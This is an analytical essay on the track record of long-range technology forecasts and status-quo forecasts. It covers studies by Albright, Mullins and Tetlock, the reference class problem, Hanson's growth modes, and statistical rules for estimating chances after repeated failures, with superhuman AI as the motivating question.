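In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a famous list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", which meant a good prediction that had come true. About 45% of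 the forecasts met this standard.

The forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% accurate, while no other field exceeded about half. Kahn and Wiener expected businesses to use computers everywhere and satellites to broadcast directly to homes. Kay adds that they foresaw instant electronic credit and banking, and pocket pagers that might even become two-way telephones. Their worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright attributes the success in computing to a trend that forecasters could extend, since computers had been getting more capable and less expensive for years by 1967. He thinks such trends sustain themselves, because cheaper components let more people experiment, and the resulting improvements lower costs again. The experience curve for solar panels is similar. But Albright formed this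 explanation after he saw the scores, and steady trends can end, as the rise in airliner speeds did in 1958.

Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers this extreme overconfidence. He checks his reading against a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That range, from odds of 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, corresponds to probabilities of 17% to 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the 100 likelier innovations more than 83%.

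Kahn and Wiener also listed ten radical possibilities, including interstellar travel and antigravity. They did not believe any would happen by 2000, and none did. So in the same book, their forecasts of change were right 45% of the time and their status-quo forecasts 100% of the time. This is weak evidence that status-quo forecasts are more accurate in general, because Kahn and Wiener chose the ten possibilities for being extreme. Had they predicted that none of their 100 likely innovations would happen, about 45% of those forecasts would have been wrong.

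Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation Muehlhauser worked for, wanted to know how far ahead it could usefully plan and commissioned a larger study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Her team extracted 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*, the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, and reports by NASA and the United Nations. They could establish the outcomes of 435 forecasts, of which 152 (35%) succeeded.

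Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Longer forecasts therefore had wider windows, 18 years for a thirty-year forecast and six for a ten-year one. This affects one of her more surprising findings, that distant forecasts did no worse than nearer ones (34% succeeded at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that).

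Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those from expert panels. The comparison is weaker than it looks because practically all the expert forecasts came from one document, RAND's 1964 study, whose panel may have chosen unusually hard questions. Mullins also found that, overall, predicted events were as likely to arrive early as late, which is more direct evidence on whether forecasters habitually expect too much change or too little.

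She also concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, did not find her model of such a guess convincing. An uninformed guess about which of two parties will win an election should be right half the time, but it is much less clear how often an uninformed guess about the year of an event would be right. Many old forecasts are also too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, without stating how accurate they had to be.

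### Disputed scores for futurists

Such vagueness helps explain how two people can examine professional futurists' records and reach opposite verdicts. The programmer Dan Luu took most of his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing them for their successes or failures. He rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions 7% accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku's 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon's 10%. Several others had predicted too little, too vaguely or too far ahead for him to give a percentage.

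Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, judged futurists more favorably in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He chose the three most famous science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century because their fame came from their stories, not from accurate predictions. The company Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions it found. The table shows those that looked at least thirty years ahead. The last column counts unclear cases as failures.

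| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Success rate without unclear cases | Success rate if unclear cases failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Even the stricter rates are several times Luu's. The two men scored different people, but that explains at most part of the gap, because judges also disagree about the same person. Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. Luu checked the list that one article had cited for this figure and got 7%. Karnofsky relies on two other assessments, both of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false, but almost three times as many of those for 2019 were false as true. Asimov's scores vary widely too. In a comparison of experts with psychics by the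 Center for Inquiry (1997), the experts averaged 16% and Asimov scored zero, though the experts made only about seven predictions each. H. G. Wells did much better. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in his 1901 book were at least partly right, which is a generous standard.

A success rate also depends on how hard the predictions were. Luu gives Bryan Caplan, the economist who bet on a Republican recovery, a score of 100%, and attributes this to his making very conservative predictions and accepting bets that other people should not have offered. Some of Heinlein's few correct predictions were also conservative, such as his prediction that nobody would invent time travel. Arb rated difficulty from 1, for what everyone already knew, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to support it. Of the predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of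 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein only 1 of 17. One of Asimov's, from 1964, was that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, while people planned a crewed expedition. The first half of this prediction, a status-quo forecast, came true.

Karnofsky and Luu are partly answering different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, and he considers a success rate of 40 to 50% on surprising predictions good enough. Luu asks which forecasting methods are reliable. He finds that futurists who apply one big idea to everything do badly and "round up" the facts to suit it. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and he expected the gain to exceed a full year within a decade. The true figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Kurzweil was forecasting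 from a trend, but he exaggerated it and assumed it would accelerate.

Luu's criticism of method is convincing. His low scores are a useful warning about people who predict the future for a living, but they don't show that predictions of technological change nearly always fail. Wise, Albright and Mullins found that between about a third and a half came true, in samples that no single futurist dominates. taw's 0% applied to a much narrower group, beliefs in a wholly new world, and none of these samples contains enough such beliefs to test that figure.

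### "No change" as a benchmark

A fairer test gives the same questions to a forecaster and to a simple rule. Starting in the 1980s, Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of this kind, in which about 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than rules that automatically predicted more of the same. Experts who used many kinds of evidence and admitted doubt sometimes beat those rules, though not by much. Experts who organised everything around one idea did worse than random guessing and were much more likely to call an event "certain" or "impossible".

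The experts tended to overestimate the probability of change and underestimate the probability that the status quo would continue, according to CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's findings. Tetlock thinks the media encourage this. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*), he imagines a producer choosing between a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who thinks things will probably stay as they are.

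Yet *What we got wrong*, a review by the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), lists bias *towards* the status quo among the reasons that past forecasts failed. Both can be true, because Tetlock asked about particular changes, and asking about a coup makes it easier to imagine, but nobody thinks to ask about some other changes. The Economist's preview of 2011 didn't mention the Arab uprisings or the Japanese earthquake and tsunami, and Gardner and Tetlock know of nobody who forecast either.

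Tetlock's later work extends the test to 25 years. In 1988 and 1997 he asked 47 people, some of them specialists, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and in 1997 also how likely various borders were to change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last deadline had passed in 2022. They had excluded cases with obvious answers, such as whether Iceland would become a nuclear power, but the status quo still survived 25 years in 88% of the nuclear cases and 77% of the border cases.

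They used the Brier score, which is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If change occurs in a share b of cases, a rule that always forecasts zero has an average score of b, because it gets 1 when change occurs and 0 otherwise. A rule that always forecasts b averages b(1 − b), which is lower by b². For the nuclear questions over 25 years, b is 0.12, so the two rules score about 0.12 and 0.105. On this measure, always forecasting zero does only slightly worse than always forecasting b when change is rare.

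Under another common measure, the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives probability f to an event that happens receives a penalty of −ln(f), which is infinite when f is zero. To use this measure, Tetlock and colleagues had to replace the zeros, which made up 65% of the answers, with 0.01. Some of those zeros arose because the questionnaire required answers in steps of 0.1, with very small chances rounded down.

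Nuclear specialists beat the no-change rule by a wide margin at 10 and 25 years, and generalists mostly beat it narrowly. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that for a random pair of countries, one that became a declared nuclear power and one that did not, the specialists' 25-year forecasts gave the right country the higher probability 97% of the time, and the generalists' 89%. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, but both groups beat a rule that used the true base rate. Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons but underestimated border changes, so no single correction for "too much change" would have helped with both.

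The sample was small, with four specialists in 1988, and the same few events decided most of the scores. Still, it is a clear case of people who knew the subject doing better than a forecast of "nothing will change" over a quarter of a century.

The same figures show why that rule is hard to beat over short periods. If the chance of change is f each year, the chance of at least one change in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 23% chance over 25 years corresponds to about 1% a year, or less than 0.1% a month. Someone who predicted each month that a disputed border would not move that month would be right more than 999 times in 1,000.

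Prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the odds of events like a bill passing by June, mostly cover such short periods. The share of questions that end in "no" is not very informative, because it depends on which questions people write. Anyone can raise it by asking every week whether a healthy president will leave office by Friday. A more useful measure is whether "no" wins more often than the forecasters expect. If a market prices "yes" at 10 cents, a bet on "no" costs 90 cents and pays a dollar, so someone who always makes that bet and wins 90% of the time only breaks even. Karnofsky mentions a 2021 analysis of the platforms Metaculus and PredictionBook that included forecasts of five years or more, but he found it hard to tell whether the forecasters had done well. The 2022 tournament in which individual forecasters failed to beat a no-change rule is better evidence, because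 it compared them with the rule on the same questions.

### Whether status-quo forecasts now fail sooner

The dates in the cases so far allow a rough check of the LessWrong commenter's claim that status-quo forecasts had been failing "with increasing speed". Three well-known forecasts about rockets and spaceflight help fill the long gap between the nuclear energy and Go cases.

On 13 January 1920 a New York Times editorial mocked Robert Goddard, an American physicist who had described how a rocket might reach the Moon. The writer thought a rocket would not work in empty space because it would have nothing to push against. But a rocket gets its thrust from the gas it throws out behind it, and Goddard had already tested this in a vacuum chamber. The Soviet probe Luna 2 hit the Moon in September 1959. The newspaper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

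Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that nobody knew how to build a rocket that could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a city. He was confident that nobody would build one for a very long time. A Soviet R-7 missile flew more than 3,000 miles in August 1957, though its dummy warhead broke up on the way down. The United States put its first intercontinental missiles on alert in 1959.

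Richard Woolley, Britain's new Astronomer Royal, called talk of space travel "utter bilge" in January 1956, mainly because he doubted that anyone would ever pay for it. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite 21 months later and put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April 1961.

| Status-quo forecast | Date | Event that refuted it | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Conte: no flying machine | 1888 | Wright brothers' flight, 1903 | 15 |
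| Newcomb: no machine to carry a man | September 1901 | The same flight | 2.3 |
| New York Times: no flight for a million years | October 1903 | The same flight | 0.2 |
| New York Times: no rocket to the Moon | January 1920 | Luna 2, 1959 | 39.7 |
| Rutherford: no atomic power | September 1933 | Chicago reactor, 1942 | 9.2 |
| Bush: no intercontinental missile | December 1945 | R-7 flight, 1957 | 11.7 |
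| Woolley: no space travel | January 1956 | Gagarin's flight, 1961 | 5.3 |
| Hut: perhaps no computer win at Go for a century | July 1997 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 | 18.6 |
| Coulom: perhaps ten more years for Go | 2014 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, 2015 | Under 2 |
| Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold standard | 2022 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems, 2025 | About 3 |

The lags show no clear trend over time. A forecast from 1903 had the shortest lag, and one from 1997 had the second longest. Across the ten forecasts, the rank correlation between date and lag is −0.10, where −1 would mean that every later forecast failed faster than the one before it. With only ten cases, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the correlation were about −0.65 or lower.

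Even the sign of the correlation depends on how one judges the lags. The 1920 editorial made a claim about physics that Goddard's experiments had already refuted, so one could give it a lag of zero, which changes the correlation to +0.08. Woolley's lag falls to under two years if a satellite counts as space travel, and Rutherford's doubles to 18 years if he meant generating electricity.

A longer table might well show shorter lags for more recent forecasts, but that would not show that forecasts now fail faster. A forecast from 1900 has had 126 years to fail, while one from 2020 can appear in the table today only if it failed within about six years. Forecasts from 2020 that will fail later, such as in 2050, are missing from the table.

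To see how large this effect is, suppose that every status-quo forecast has the same 5% chance of failing in each year, whenever somebody made it. The average lag is then 20 years for every generation of forecasts, if one waits long enough. But somebody who compiled a table of failures in 2026 would find this:

| Year of forecast | Share that has failed by 2026 | Average lag of those that failed |
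|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 99.8% | 19.8 years |
| 1976 | 92% | 15.8 years |
| 2000 | 74% | 10.7 years |
| 2016 | 40% | 5.1 years |
| 2020 | 26% | 3.4 years |

The lags appear to shrink by more than four-fifths although nothing has sped up.

Other biases shorten the lags, whenever the forecast was made. A forecast that fails within weeks makes a better story than one that fails after sixty years, so more people retell it. Sceptics also tend to write when somebody is visibly trying to do the thing, because they have little reason to write earlier. Newcomb published his second article on flight two weeks after Langley's machine fell into the Potomac, when several inventors were close to success.

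Researchers could settle the matter by collecting status-quo forecasts from several periods, each with a definite event and date. They would have to choose the forecasts without regard to outcome and include those that still stand. They could then compare the share from each period that failed within a fixed time, such as ten years, leaving out any forecast more recent than that. Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, and they count the years each one has survived so far.

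Tetlock's nuclear questions allow a small version of this comparison, because he asked about 21 candidates in both 1988 and 1997. Within 25 years of each date, three of the 1988 candidates and two of the 1997 candidates had declared themselves nuclear powers with a test. These figures show no acceleration, but they are weak evidence either way, because Pakistan and North Korea account for two of the changes in each group.

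A convincing study would need many more forecasts. If the yearly chance of failure had doubled from 1% to 2%, the share of forecasts that fail within ten years would rise from about 10% to 18%. Researchers would need roughly 250 forecasts from each period to have a good chance of detecting that difference. The two groups would also need to cover a similar mix of subjects. If most of the recent forecasts were about AI, a higher failure rate might only show that AI is developing quickly, which METR's measurements already show.

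Some forecasts suitable for scoring already exist. Mullins's team recorded forecasts that something would stay the same, such as one that most people would still live in Asia in 2000, which researchers could score separately. Before the Chicago world's fair of 1893, a press syndicate asked 74 writers, officials and business leaders to describe American life in the 1990s, according to American Heritage. It collected these predictions about a century ahead, so nobody could have picked them for being right or wrong. Finding and scoring old predictions has always been slow, but *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes promising early attempts to automate Arb's method.

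## Choosing which past cases to count

Mullins's team found that 35% of long-range forecasts came true, whereas taw put the success rate of beliefs in a new world at zero. Someone who wants to know whether superhuman AI will transform the world could start from either figure, or from many others. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem, which Reichenbach described in 1949.

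Roth and Tolbert discuss a philosophers' example in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025). Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid to get in. Ten of the 1,000 were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we count him as a spectator, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian. The narrowest class, Canadian Scouts, contains nobody else, so it offers no other cases from which to estimate the chance.

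We don't need to choose between these classes here, because we can work out that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people if none were both. Only ten people paid, so at least one was a Canadian Scout, and that must be Alfred. Real cases are seldom this clear, but their details can still outweigh every base rate.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem gets easier for people who make thousands of predictions. If two statistical models disagree about many hospital patients, researchers can check what happened to those patients and correct at least one of the models. This doesn't help with a one-time event, such as the first arrival of superhuman AI. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that people who treat probability as personal confidence instead of a frequency face a version of the same problem.

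taw classed superhuman AI with prophecies of a new world. It could equally be a major invention. For that class, Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), estimates a chance of between about 1% and 18% that an invention transforms society, depending on which inventions one lists. A third possibility is to class it with the few occasions when the whole world economy began to grow much faster.

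### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, developed the third option. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he divides human history into three eras, each with an economy that doubled at roughly regular intervals.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up on the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | About 250-fold | 7 |
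| Industry | 15 years | About 60-fold | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson writes that if another shift sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a longer range, about three weeks to three months. His range fits the doubling time of about six years that Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, expected industry to approach eventually.

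The industrial economy has already doubled more times than the foraging or farming economies did, so by this count the next shift is overdue. Animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared. If that is the better guide, Hanson would expect the shift by about 2075. He thinks the most likely cause is machines that replace human labour, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. A breakthrough confined to manufacturing would improve only a small part of the economy.

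Hanson also uses these eras to predict who would benefit. In his 2008 blog post *Outside View of Singularity*, he notes that Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little compared with the rest of Western Europe. He argues that the advantage of going first has shrunk with each shift, so he doesn't expect one AI in a basement to take over the world.

Someone who accepts this class still has to choose whether to count shifts per century or per doubling of the economy. Two shifts in two million years is a rate of 0.01% per century. But two shifts in 26 doublings is about one in 13, and at 15 years per doubling, a century contains nearly seven doublings, so the chance of a shift is about 40% per century. Counting doublings makes sense if a bigger economy gives more people the chance to discover a faster way to grow, but two shifts are too few to show whether that is right.

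The data are also poor. For the foraging era, Hanson relies on a few population estimates, mostly from genetics, which are consistent with steady growth but cannot establish it. He concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the evidence on the early eras is weak. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had built a rival model doubted that elaborate mathematics gives more insight here than verbal debate.

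Recent growth counts against the version of the model that Hanson preferred in 1998, though it is only a partial test. In that version, industrial growth alone would double output every 6.3 years and reach half its full effect in about 2020. World output should therefore have been growing by 5 to 6% a year around then, but the usual rate has been about 3%. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend. Hanson never claimed much certainty, and the abstract of the paper's final version says only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

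### Whether anyone predicted the earlier revolutions

The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions both created new worlds, so taw's 0% success rate can apply only to new worlds that people believed in beforehand.

Nobody can check whether any forager predicted farming, because people were growing crops at least 5,000 years before anyone invented writing.

Some people foresaw parts of the Industrial Revolution. In the thirteenth century Roger Bacon, an English friar, wrote that people could build ships without rowers, carriages without animals and machines that fly. He gave no date and did not suggest that they would make everyone richer. The Marquis de Condorcet came closer in 1793, while hiding from arrest in revolutionary France. He predicted that land would yield far more food, that people would work less for what they needed and that they would live much longer. All of this came true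 in the industrial countries. But he also expected war and inequality between nations to disappear, and British cotton mills had already been running for two decades when he wrote. Even so, his partial success rules out a 0% success rate for beliefs in a new world, unless there is some other reason to leave his book out of the count.

Whether anyone predicted the revolutions matters much less for estimating how often such changes happen than for judging forecasters, because a revolution that nobody expected still changed how people lived. Hanson thinks his own forecast sounds fantastic, but notes that a correct forecast of farming or industry would have sounded "similarly fantastic" beforehand.

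That is a good reason not to reject a forecast for sounding strange, but it gives little support to any particular forecast. The two revolutions are evidence that growth can speed up enormously. They don't show that AI will cause another speedup, or that one will happen this century. Hanson stresses that inventions rarely have this effect. He finds that writing, plastics and computers all left the economy's basic growth rate unchanged, and that no single technology visibly changed world growth between 1950 and 2003.

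### Yudkowsky's objection and the case for rough classes

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky proposes his own class, which groups self-improving AI with the origin of life and the point at which human design began to work alongside evolution. A forecast of "more of the same" before either event would have been badly wrong. But he offers this class mainly to show how easy it is to make one up. People will know which class was right only after the outcome, when it is too late to use it in a forecast. If a single AI suddenly improves itself, they will say it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerates, they will say it was like the start of farming, and if nothing happens, they will compare it to the failed prophecies.

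Yudkowsky suspects that people usually reach a conclusion first and then look for a class of past cases that supports it. When he and Hanson discussed how aliens might treat us, Hanson thought the obvious comparison was past contact between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't instead extrapolate the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology improves, which would suggest extremely peaceful aliens.

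His other complaint is that people use a reference class to end the argument. He accepts this for forecasts about homework, but not for self-improving AI, which has no comparable set of past cases. Hanson replied that he had spent years debating the details and had never tried to stop the discussion. That describes his conduct fairly, but his 2008 post told readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next shift as an exception, which invited them to discount counterarguments before hearing them.

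The best defence of reference classes comes from forecasting tournaments. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues studied the reasons people gave for their forecasts. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium- or longer-range missile during a period of about three months in 2019. One forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. The researchers trained a program to recognise reasoning of the second kind and found that the most accurate forecasters used it more often.

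This improves on evidence from 2016, which relied on forecasters ticking a box to report how they had reasoned. But it is still a correlation, and good forecasters may do many other things well. The questions ran from a few weeks to a little over a year, and most concerned politics, where similar events are common. Karvetski and colleagues warn that a shrewd judgement about an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude class that lumps together dissimilar cases. So the tournaments support starting with a rough class when there is a record to consult, but they provide little evidence about a transformation with two or three disputed precedents.

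Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks the phrase "outside view" hides this difference. *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists things he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and finding an idea too weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. People had called one well-known model of AI timelines both an outside view and an inside view. He worries that people give "this sounds like science fiction" the credibility of a method that researchers have tested. He proposed that people stop using both terms and name the method they mean.

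A reviewer on LessWrong objected that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and that the slogan "taboo the outside view" had made some conversations worse. The reviewer would keep the term "outside view" but ask people what they mean by it. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by his stronger rule. The milder rule seems enough, because a listener who asks "which past cases, and how many?" can quickly learn whether the speaker is relying on a record or only on a feeling.

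### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Freitas-Groff tried to use many classes, instead of defending one, to set a prior for the claim that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070. A prior is the probability to start from before considering the details of the case. The table shows the fifty-year probability that each class suggests. The averages give more weight to the estimates that Freitas-Groff found more credible.

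| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that meet a newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Accidents with AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

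Different ways of combining and interpreting the classes gave priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. An ordinary average across the classes is about 4%, while a geometric mean, which gives very small estimates more influence, is about 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower.

The same extinctions give very different rates depending on which species are counted as precedents. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived, so counting humans alone gives 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the others, so the average for a great ape is about 6%. Humans are also one of roughly 450 primate species, and the average for a primate is 0.1%.

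Freitas-Groff accepts that people can keep proposing rival classes but finds this "not all that damning", because some classes are more plausible than others and a class should be a starting point for discussion. The exercise at least shows what someone must believe to reach a high or low estimate. Most of the worry comes from comparing AI to a new species, and most of the reassurance from comparing it to an asteroid. It is therefore more useful to argue about whether AI systems would compete with people for resources than about the averages. One person chose the classes, so the range is not a margin of error, and the true probability could lie outside it.

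### How both sides can have a record of zero

taw said that beliefs in a new world never come true, and Yudkowsky joked that beliefs in an unchanged future never do either. It may seem that one of them must be wrong. But "everything will stay the same" denies every possible change at once, so a single change is enough to refute it. Its failure doesn't show that any particular change was likely.

Suppose 100 possible inventions each have an independent 3% chance of appearing this century. On average, three of them will appear, so a sceptic who says "no" to each one is right 97% of the time. But the chance that none of them appears is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%, so someone who says "none of these will happen" is wrong about 95% of the time.

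Now suppose that enthusiasts announce 20 of the 100 in advance. The chance that all 20 announcements fail is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. A historian at the end of the century could therefore easily find that every enthusiast was wrong and that everyone who expected no change was wrong too, even though each invention had a 3% chance.

The 95% depends on the inventions being independent. If all 100 needed the same breakthrough, and so appeared together or not at all, "none will happen" would be right 97% of the time. Real inventions fall between these two cases, since many rely on shared advances such as better engines or cheaper computing.

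The size of the change also matters. New inventions appear in every modern century, so a forecast that there will be none will fail. But a forecast that no revolution on the scale of farming or industry would begin within the next hundred years would have been right in most centuries since people first planted crops. Yudkowsky's zero applies only to the first forecast, while sceptics about transformative AI usually have the second in mind.

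### Tests for a reference class

People should decide what belongs in a class before they look at how its members turned out. Taw already knew that the prophets had failed, and the commenter who replied with penicillin and computers already knew that those had succeeded. One way to avoid this problem is to use a list written in advance, such as the one in Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book. A forecaster still has to decide whether a new proposal belongs with the book's likely innovations or its radical ones, but can no longer pick the members of either group to get a preferred answer.

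The cases in a class should also have similar causes. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Outside View isn’t magic* (2017) that Hanson's shifts fail this test because each has its own local explanation. He asks whether newly found documents about the Industrial Revolution would change anyone's view of how farming began. A reader answered that enough documents might, since both shifts may have depended on how quickly new ideas spread. It is worth asking of any class whether evidence about one case would change our view of the others.

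Knowing what causes a pattern also shows where the pattern stops applying. Armstrong's example is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. Schools that are judged by test scores find ways to raise the scores without teaching better. But a central bank can safely target national output, because no shoe factory gains by faking its tiny share of the total. A list of failed targets would not have been enough to predict that exception.

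Finally, a class is useless if it would have ruled out every new technology. "Things that nobody has ever done" would have put the chance of success at zero for aeroplanes in 1902 and for nuclear reactors in 1941. When taw wrote in January 2010, no factory had ever mass-produced 16-nanometre processors, yet manufacturers were doing so within about six years. The opposite mistake is to use a class that rules out nothing. "Ideas that experts once ridiculed" includes both the aeroplane and perpetual motion, and anyone who remembers only the successes will have no reason to reject the next perpetual motion machine.

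## Turning a record of no successes into a probability

Dividing the number of successes by the number of trials is the obvious way to estimate a probability from a record, but it gives zero whenever there have been no successes, whether people have failed 50 times or once. Using this method, someone who missed a dartboard with her first throw would conclude that she could never hit it. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the method also gives no chance to any technology that nobody has invented yet. Statisticians commonly use better methods, none of which gives a probability of exactly zero after a finite number of failures.

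### The rule of succession

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the best-known method. It applies when every trial has the same unknown probability of success, p. Laplace assumed that before the trials begin, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior.

For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, this chance is ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 failures in a row is likewise 1/(n + 2). If the first n trials have failed, the chance that the next one also fails is the second average divided by the first, (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance that it succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If s of the n trials have succeeded, the same averaging gives the full rule of succession, (s + 1)/(n + 2).

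A race shows why the answer is simple. Suppose 51 runners of unknown ability run one at a time in random order, and nobody beats the first runner's time. That makes 50 failed attempts to beat her time. A 52nd runner is equally likely to rank in any of the 52 places, so the chance that he is the fastest is 1/52.

After 50 failures, the next trial has a 1/52 chance of success, or 1.9%. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). For the next 50 trials this is 50/101, or about 50%. On Laplace's assumptions, someone who has watched 50 attempts fail can reasonably expect the next one to fail, but would be rash to predict that the next 50 all will.

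Epoch AI explains the added 1 and 2 as "virtual trials". The forecaster behaves as if she had seen one success and one failure before the record began, because she knows that both can happen. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took history to be 5,000 years long and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at about 1.8 million to one. He added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands why the sun rises, since the rule is meant for people who know only the count.

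### Jeffreys' prior and the rule of three

Other starting assumptions give different answers. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1, in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)). He wanted the result to be the same whether people described a chance as a probability or as betting odds. His prior adds half a virtual success and half a virtual failure to the record, so after 50 failures the chance of success on the next trial is 0.5/51, or about 1%.

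Medical researchers often ask instead how large the chance could be without making the record surprising. If a drug has harmed none of the first n patients, they find the chance of harm, p, at which n safe patients in a row would happen only 5% of the time. They solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives a value close to 3/n when n is large. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" among doctors in 1983. The upper limit on the chance is 1 in 500 after 1,500 patients without a bad reaction, and 6% after 50 attempts without a success.

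| Method, after 50 failures | Next trial | At least one success in the next 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Past successes divided by trials | 0 | 0 |
| Jeffreys' prior | 1.0% | 29% |
| Rule of succession | 1.9% | 50% |
| Rule of three (upper limit) | 6% | 95% |

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the chance, not an estimate of it, so a doctor who quoted 6% as the likely risk would usually be far too pessimistic. But 50 failures don't rule out a 6% chance per trial, and an event with that chance will almost certainly happen within the next 50 trials.

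### Flight in 1903

To apply any of these formulas to a technology, a forecaster has to decide what a trial is and when the trials began. In 1799 George Cayley, an English landowner, engraved on a silver disc a flying machine with fixed wings, a tail and a separate means of propulsion, which is roughly the plan of a modern aeroplane. A forecaster who counted each year from 1799 on as a failed trial would have had 104 failures by the start of 1903. The rule of succession would then have given a 10/115 chance, or 8.7%, that someone would succeed within the next ten years.

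People had dreamed of flying for much longer than that. Archytas, a Greek philosopher, supposedly built a flying wooden dove in about 400 BC. The record could just as easily start later, with Otto Lilienthal's first successful glides in 1891.

| Start of the count | Failed years by 1903 | Chance of success in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Archytas, about 400 BC | 2,300 | 0.4% |
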